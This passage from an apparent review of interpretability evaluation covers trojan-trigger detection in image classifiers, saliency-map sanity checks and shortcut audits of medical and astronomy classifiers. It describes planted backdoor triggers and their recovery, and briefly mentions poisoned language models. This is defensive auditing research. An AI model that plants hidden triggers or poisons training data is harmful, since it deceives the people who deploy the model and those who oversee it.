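They first ran attribution methods on pictures that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage that an auditor would rarely have. They tested 16 methods on the ResNet50 and on a VGG-19 with the same trojans. For each method, they calculated the correlation between its heat map and the true position of the patch over 100 images. The baseline was an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

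Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, sampled Shapley values and the plain gradient did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and most other methods struggled to match it. The test suits occlusion unusually well because a sliding square is good at finding a compact patch. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features, as it did with b and c in model Q. The test also assumes that the network uses the whole patch. If the network recognised the smiley by its eyes, an accurate heat map would lose points for leaving out the mouth.

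### Synthesising the trigger

Tools that construct images don't need a picture that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones. Each tool produced ten images for every trojan, and 1,000 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 evaluated each tool, and another group saw the images from all nine.

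No tool helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. Four tools did best. One was a version of activation maximisation applied to the unit for the trojan's target class. Two used a GAN to produce patches that change the classifier's answer when pasted into other pictures. The fourth, SNAFUE, searched a large collection of real images for patches that activate the network similarly to the synthetic patches. Images of hidden units were less useful than images of the class unit. All nine tools together did slightly better than any one alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

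No tool worked for style triggers. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, but it was less accurate and less consistent than people.

Activation maximisation can miss a trigger partly because the "cicada" unit in this network resembles model Q. Either a cicada or a fork can activate it, so a search can succeed by drawing cicadas and never produce a fork. Pasting a patch into other pictures doesn't prevent this by itself, since a patch showing a cicada would also change the answer, so the search must also be steered away from the target class.

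*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to beat the earlier record of 49% on the same 12 trojans. The winning entry fine-tuned a GAN to make patches that change the network's answer, with a penalty on patches that resemble the target class. Another entry, FEUD, used a similar penalty, then used CLIP to describe the resulting patch and a diffusion model to redraw it more realistically. A third entry maximised activations directly, and its makers found that strong natural features tended to hide the triggers.

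The competition also included four secret trojans. The organisers' rules, in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, allowed each entrant one guess per trigger.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved GAN patches | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| FEUD | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Direct activation maximisation | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
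| SNAFUE | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The answers were open-ended, so these successes are unlikely to be luck. They are also more impressive than a correct choice among eight options, because a vague image may be enough to rule out seven wrong options but not to suggest the right answer without the list.

TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept. It uses CLIP to translate a word into a direction in the studied network's activations, then measures how much a class's score changes in that direction. An automated version compares the results with those from a clean ImageNet network and lists the words to which only the trojaned network is unusually sensitive. *TextCAVs* (2024) came third in the main contest, behind the GAN patches and FEUD, but tied for first on the secret trojans.

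The competition was easier than an audit in two ways. The organisers named the class that each trojan produced, so entrants only had to find the trigger. And both entries that found all four secret triggers could use a clean network for comparison. When a flaw comes from the ordinary training data, every network trained on that data may share it, so comparing them might not reveal it.

GPT-6 Astra's attempts on poisoned language models, described at the start, suggest that detecting a trojan in a network is much easier than finding what triggers it.

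### Planted and natural flaws

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans may also be easier to find than ordinary flaws, because networks tend to learn them as unusually strong associations. They therefore used SNAFUE to search a ResNet18 for flaws that nobody had planted. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five classes the network most often confused with it and selected ten real image patches that might cause the confusion.

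Of these 50,000 patches, 6.9% changed the answer to the chosen class at least half the time when pasted into random positions. Patches cut from pictures of the chosen class did so 10.4% of the time. Some successful patches suggest that the network learned shortcuts from its training data. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network answer "carton", and adding a young child to a picture of a tandem could make it answer "tricycle".

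Anyone can check such a finding by pasting in the patch, so it does not require a planted answer. But this check cannot measure how many natural flaws the search missed. SNAFUE missed three of the four secret trojans, so the number could be high.

The method also worked much worse between unrelated classes. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the network classify pictures of clothing as vehicles or traffic signs, only one of 1,000 real patches succeeded at least half the time.

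### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test an explanation method without planting anything, by destroying what a network has learned. If a heat map still looks the same, it cannot have depended on the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this in two ways:

- Random weights: replace the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and compare the heat maps at each stage.
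- Random labels: shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its heat maps with those of a normal network.

Heat maps from the plain gradient changed in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Maps from Guided Backprop, which removes negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

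An Integrated Gradients map of a junco still showed the bird after several layers had received random weights. The signs of the scores had become unrelated to the original signs, but a map that displays only the strength of each score hides this change. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the shape of the input appears in the map regardless of what the network computes. This effect was especially strong on handwritten digits, where the background is zero.

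Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures could explain some of these failures. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, and the trained network's map is correct. They designed tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

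They showed example maps instead of scoring a large sample, so their evidence is less systematic than the original checks, though it fits the results with planted tags. Guided Backprop matched the ideal map best when the network used the tag, but it also gave the highest similarity when the network ignored the tag. The method seems sensitive to what a network has learned while still marking conspicuous things that don't affect the answer.

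Passing the checks is even less informative than failing them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that random noise maps score highly because each new map differs from the last. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that methods such as RISE pass automatically because they use only the network's scores. This argument is reasonable, but a method can depend on the network and still be uninformative, as the identical Shapley values of P and Q show.

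### A statistical baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that findings about a trained network should have to be stronger than what the same analysis finds in random networks.

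Their test works with any numerical measure of how well an explanation fits. For an attribution, this could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing each input. One calculates the measure for the trained network and for several networks of the same design with random weights. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

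A small p means that random networks rarely do as well.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the test on small classifiers trained to read information from the activations of BERT. The classifiers could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, whichever layer they were trained on. But when the analysis was repeated on 20 versions of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained network was significantly better than the random networks. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can presumably learn which activations go with words such as "awful". In a second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained network were significantly better than the random networks.

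The random networks thus removed many findings but not all. With only 20 random networks, however, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network must beat every random one to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for separate tests of BERT's 12 layers, the step missing from the salmon analysis, would require at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call this a very low bar. A network can differ from a random one in many ways, and several incompatible explanations may pass the test. Méloux and colleagues trace the deeper problem to questions that cannot be settled with the available data, and recommend that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is, as they would for other statistical estimates.

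### Predicting how a unit will respond

Pictures meant to show what a unit responds to can be checked against the unit's activations, which are known. If the pictures are informative, people who see them should be able to predict which of two new photographs activates the unit more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception V1's feature maps, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at every position in the picture.

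Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. These were either synthetic images, made by activation maximisation without a GAN, or real photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the map strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

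With photographs, people were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. When participants saw only one strongly activating picture, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps chosen because they looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones. The two experiments had only ten and 23 participants, but the advantage of photographs appeared in both.

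The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the reference photographs and the correct answers both come from the pictures that activate the feature map most. A person can therefore match them by overall resemblance without knowing which feature the map responds to. Supporters of synthetic images claim that such images show what that feature is.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a feature map and covered part of each with a square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who knows that the feature map responds to a dog and not to the grass around it should choose the copy in which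 the dog is still visible.

| Reference pictures | Crowd workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images were no better than photographs, and neither helped much. People can do better than chance without any reference pictures because a network trained to recognise objects tends to respond to objects. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was right 63% of the time. Always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied pixels, which requires no understanding, was also right 63% of the time.

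The 82% from the first study and the 67% from the second are hard to compare because their baselines differ. The first is 32 points above guessing, and the second is only seven points above what people achieve by looking at the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the first study online and again found that photographs were more helpful, so the change of task, rather than the switch to crowd workers, probably explains the different result.

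Both studies used a single synthesis method, and images from a GAN might have given different results. Synthetic images are also more useful when no available photograph shows what the network responds to. For example, a collection of ordinary pictures may contain none of the smileys that make a trojaned network output "bullfrog".

In the occlusion task, accuracy depended much more on the feature map than on the kind of picture. One feature map near the top of the network seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, and people could easily see which square hid it. For another, in an early layer, the synthetic images had no obvious feature in common, and neither did the photographs. For most feature maps, accuracy was close to chance or only slightly above it.

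## Audits of medical and scientific classifiers

Classifiers built for real use have no deliberately planted flaws against which an auditor can check findings. The 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* separates two checks that are easily confused. Causal validity means that changing a feature changes the classifier's output. Causability means that the explanation makes sense to a medical expert. A hospital's lettering in the corner of an X-ray can change the output without making medical sense, while a heat map over a tumour can make sense to an expert even though the classifier ignores the tumour. Auditors can also test whether a finding holds on data from elsewhere, but few of the cases below do this for every claim.

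### An editable pneumonia model

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the pneumonia data from the 1990s in which asthma had seemed to protect patients. They fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The whole model can be shown in 56 graphs, one for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so using a readable model sacrificed little predictive performance here.

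The asthma graph again showed a lower risk of death. Before using the model to decide whom to admit, a hospital can set this graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the original study. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

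The pattern is well supported, since a rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all found it. The explanation came from doctors, who thought that asthmatic patients had "probably" been admitted at once, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The test set can't show that the edited model is better, because the asthmatic patients in it had received the same care. For chest pain and lung disease, the explanation is only a suspicion.

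Whether the asthma pattern is a flaw depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

The heart-rate graph exposed an oddity in the records. The curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and a check showed that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0. A small jump in risk at age 67 is harder to explain. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement changes people's activity and insurance, but other causes could produce the same graph.

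### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. The University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) explains that a network trained on such data can learn to recognise the source instead of the disease.

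DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation. Their Dataset I combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Dataset II combined 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work, gives these results:

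| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over it. Nine other network designs, including three made for COVID-19, showed a similar drop. The drop persisted when X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in how the datasets defined a case does not explain it.

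The drop shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, so DeGrave and colleagues first made attribution maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the image edges, the diaphragm, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side.

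The researchers then trained a CycleGAN, which has two generators and two discriminators. One generator turns negative X-rays into ones that look positive, and the other does the reverse. Training also penalizes the generators when an X-ray passed through both comes back changed. Unlike StylEx, a CycleGAN trains without the classifier, so it shows what distinguishes the two collections of images, whether or not the classifier uses it. It made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered the letters and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class, so the changes together included much of what they relied on.

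That result doesn't distinguish the effect of the lungs on the classifier from the effect of the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. The table gives the classifier's output as log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of COVID-19.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the letter from a negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 98.8% |
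| Negative X-ray gets the letter from a positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 49.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.8% |

For each edit, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The letter alone raised one patient's probability from about one in a million to one half. The other two X-rays kept their original classification, so neither the letter nor the shoulders alone determined the classification. The thesis reports that both effects also appeared in a random sample of X-rays.

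Removing a shortcut was less informative than inserting one. DeGrave cropped every X-ray to the central 75%, which cut off most of the lettering, and retrained the networks. The networks did no better on the other dataset. DeGrave's explanation is that they switched to other shortcuts, which is more likely than that the letters didn't matter. If so, they resemble the toy model Q, in which removing b has no effect as long as c remains.

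DeGrave also trained networks on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period. This dataset was about a twentieth the size of Dataset II, yet the AUC on Dataset I rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The attribution maps highlighted the lungs more, though they still highlighted some likely shortcuts. This is the best evidence that much of the problem came from how the teams had assembled their data.

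DeGrave and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, relies more on judgement. They argue that shortcuts could also explain part of the performance that remained on the other dataset. In both datasets, for example, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and the same kind of network could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly. The COVID-19 classifiers could therefore have used sex as a shortcut, but this evidence doesn't show that they did.

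Other researchers independently found related problems. The prototype in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* relied heavily on the letter "R", according to its attribution map. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a systematic review of models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays and CT scans, which found none clinically useful. It is less clear whether the flaws affected patients. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the designs, COVID-Net, perhaps only for research. The audit examined retrained copies, not the installed system.

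### Dermatologists as judges

Attribution maps are better at showing local features, such as a letter in a corner, than changes across a whole image, such as a shift in colour. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) therefore used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps already available to consumers. The audit used a version of Singla and colleagues' progressive exaggeration, modified so that the generator changes only what affects the classifier's output. For each photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant.

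Two dermatologists independently judged thousands of these pairs in a randomised, blinded procedure. They said which image looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Some images were ordinary photographs and others were dermoscopic, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical assessment |
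|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for three classifiers | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in the guidelines |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images | May indicate the part of the body |
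| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Could be skin tone, shadow or camera settings |

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of pinkness without a generator by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and recording the classifiers' outputs. Pinker images looked more benign to one classifier, DeepDerm, and more malignant to another, Scanoma, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The effects of most other attributes have not been confirmed this way, because no reliable method could add, for example, a pigment network without changing anything else.

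Darker surrounding skin is the most worrying attribute in the table and one of the least certain. Earlier research had found that such classifiers do worse on dark skin, which fits a direct effect of skin tone. But the generator may have merged skin tone with lighting, and the counterfactual images can't separate them. The frequency with which dermatologists mentioned an attribute is also a poor measure of its influence, since they could easily miss a subtle change with a large effect.

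Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. None of the five classifiers did well on a third set of photographs, which none of them had trained on.

Auditors can sometimes make the change on the patient instead of in the image, which requires no generator. DeGrave's thesis describes an earlier study of a skin-cancer classifier approved for sale in Europe. The study compared the classifier's outputs before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, the ink surgeons use, and found that the ink affected them.

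### Known signs, make-up and new hypotheses

A classifier that can make predictions doctors cannot, such as a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, may be using a visual sign unknown to medicine. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) looked for such signs with StylEx, which changes one learned attribute of an image at a time. They covered eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays.

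The program kept attributes that often changed the classifier's score by more than 0.15, and then a panel examined them. The panel included engineers and social scientists as well as an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a radiologist for the X-rays. The attributes fell into three groups:

- Known signs: types of cataract in eye photographs, and an enlarged heart in chest X-rays.
- Probable confounders: underexposed X-rays raised the "abnormal" score, and eye make-up was associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.
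- Possible discoveries: differences in the retina between people who identified as male and female, which the panel considered physiologically plausible but could not find in earlier literature.

The known signs are a useful control because they show that the method can recover something real, but they don't validate the new ones. Make-up presumably helps the classifier because women wear it more often and are also more often anaemic, but that is an interpretation. StylEx shows only that the classifier's score changes. Lang and colleagues say that their method was not designed to establish causes and describe its output as hypotheses. Testing the retinal differences would require measuring them in other people's eyes without using the classifier or the generator.

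The social scientists were useful because a panel of only doctors might look for a biological reason for every attribute and overlook make-up or the way a clinic takes its X-rays. But each kind of image had only one clinical specialist, so the medical interpretations depend on very few people.

The selection step could also hide interactions between attributes. Lang and colleagues discarded attributes that raised the score in some images and lowered it in others, because these tended to produce unrealistic pictures. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of b and c is present, adding b raises the score when c is absent and lowers it when c is present. The filter could therefore discard b, even though b affects the score in every image.

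### A search for gravitational lenses

Astronomers often know the physical properties of the objects in their images, so they can run more precise tests than medical photographs allow. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or a ring. Two neural networks had helped find about 500 promising candidates in images from the Dark Energy Survey, but nobody knew which lenses they tended to miss. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) changed one property of the images at a time and measured the average score for the correct answer.

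They blacked out a ring around the central galaxy, rather than a sliding square, and varied its radius. The score for simulated lenses fell most, to about 75%, when the ring hid the light between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds from the centre (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The bent light of a typical lens in this survey lies at about that distance, so the networks seem to rely on the right part of the image.

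The scores for ordinary galaxies hardly changed, which Jacobs and colleagues take as further support. This is weaker evidence, because those scores would also stay high if the networks classified any strange image as "not a lens". The dependence on the radius is harder to explain that way.

The changes that did not hide anything revealed more about the networks' weaknesses:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
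| Random rescaling of the colour bands | Accuracy on a balanced set fell from about 100% to 75% as the variation reached 50% |
| Fainter background galaxy | Scores fell markedly beyond a certain faintness |
| Larger or smaller ring of bent light | Almost no effect |
| Images sharper than the training images | Scores fell |

The sensitivity to blur matters most for the search, because the networks had trained on simulated lenses with a blur of about 1 arcsecond, while the survey images had a blur of about 0.8 arcseconds. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the networks may well have missed several lenses for this reason. They established the sensitivity on simulations, and the missed lenses remain an inference until someone finds them by another method, such as measuring the spectra of galaxies. Tests on 116 images of real candidates gave similar results for noise and blur. The colour changes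 also had a large effect on these images, but the sample was too small to measure it well.

The two networks also failed differently as Jacobs and colleagues added noise. One network's predictions became uncertain for every image, while the other's became confident predictions of no lens. The second response produces fewer false alarms but misses more faint lenses. Their method can find such differences only for properties that the researcher thinks to test. Because it tests each property separately, it could miss an effect that appears only when two properties change together.

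### Tissue slides and diffusion models

A black ring is a fairly mild change to a picture of the night sky, but a blank patch looks much more out of place in the microscope images of stained tissue that pathology classifiers examine. The pathology review warns that filling a region with zeros or a solid colour creates artefacts that do not resemble any tissue and distort the attribution.

The review also describes a disagreement about how much explanations matter. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology considered accuracy and performance on new data essential for AI-based tests, but explanations only desirable. The COVID-19 audit gives a reason not to rely on tests with new data alone, because a shortcut such as the patient's sex can work just as well at another hospital.

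*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes counterfactual retinal images made by a classifier-guided diffusion model. In a user study, eye specialists could hardly tell them from real images, and the images contained clinically meaningful information. They are therefore promising for teaching, or for showing patients with diabetes how their eyes might change. Their realism is less informative about the classifier, because a good diffusion model produces convincing retinas whatever the classifier relies on. An audit would also have to change the same features in real photographs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour.

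### Limits of case reports

These cases can't show how often audits succeed, because audits that find nothing unusual may go unpublished. Researchers also choose which classifiers to audit. DeGrave and colleagues suspected shortcuts in the COVID-19 classifiers from the start because of how other teams had assembled the data. Access limits the choice further. For the dermatology audit, the developers of several other well-known classifiers declined to share them.

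A study that reports no shortcuts may have examined too few attribution maps to find one. Several of the original COVID-19 papers included maps for only one to three X-rays and mentioned no problem. If a shortcut is visible in one map out of five, a random sample of three maps will contain no sign of it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), while a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include a map that shows it. DeGrave and colleagues recommend examining a large random sample, though this takes a lot of expert time.

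Finding one shortcut does not rule out others, and more maps help find only those in a specific part of the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19.
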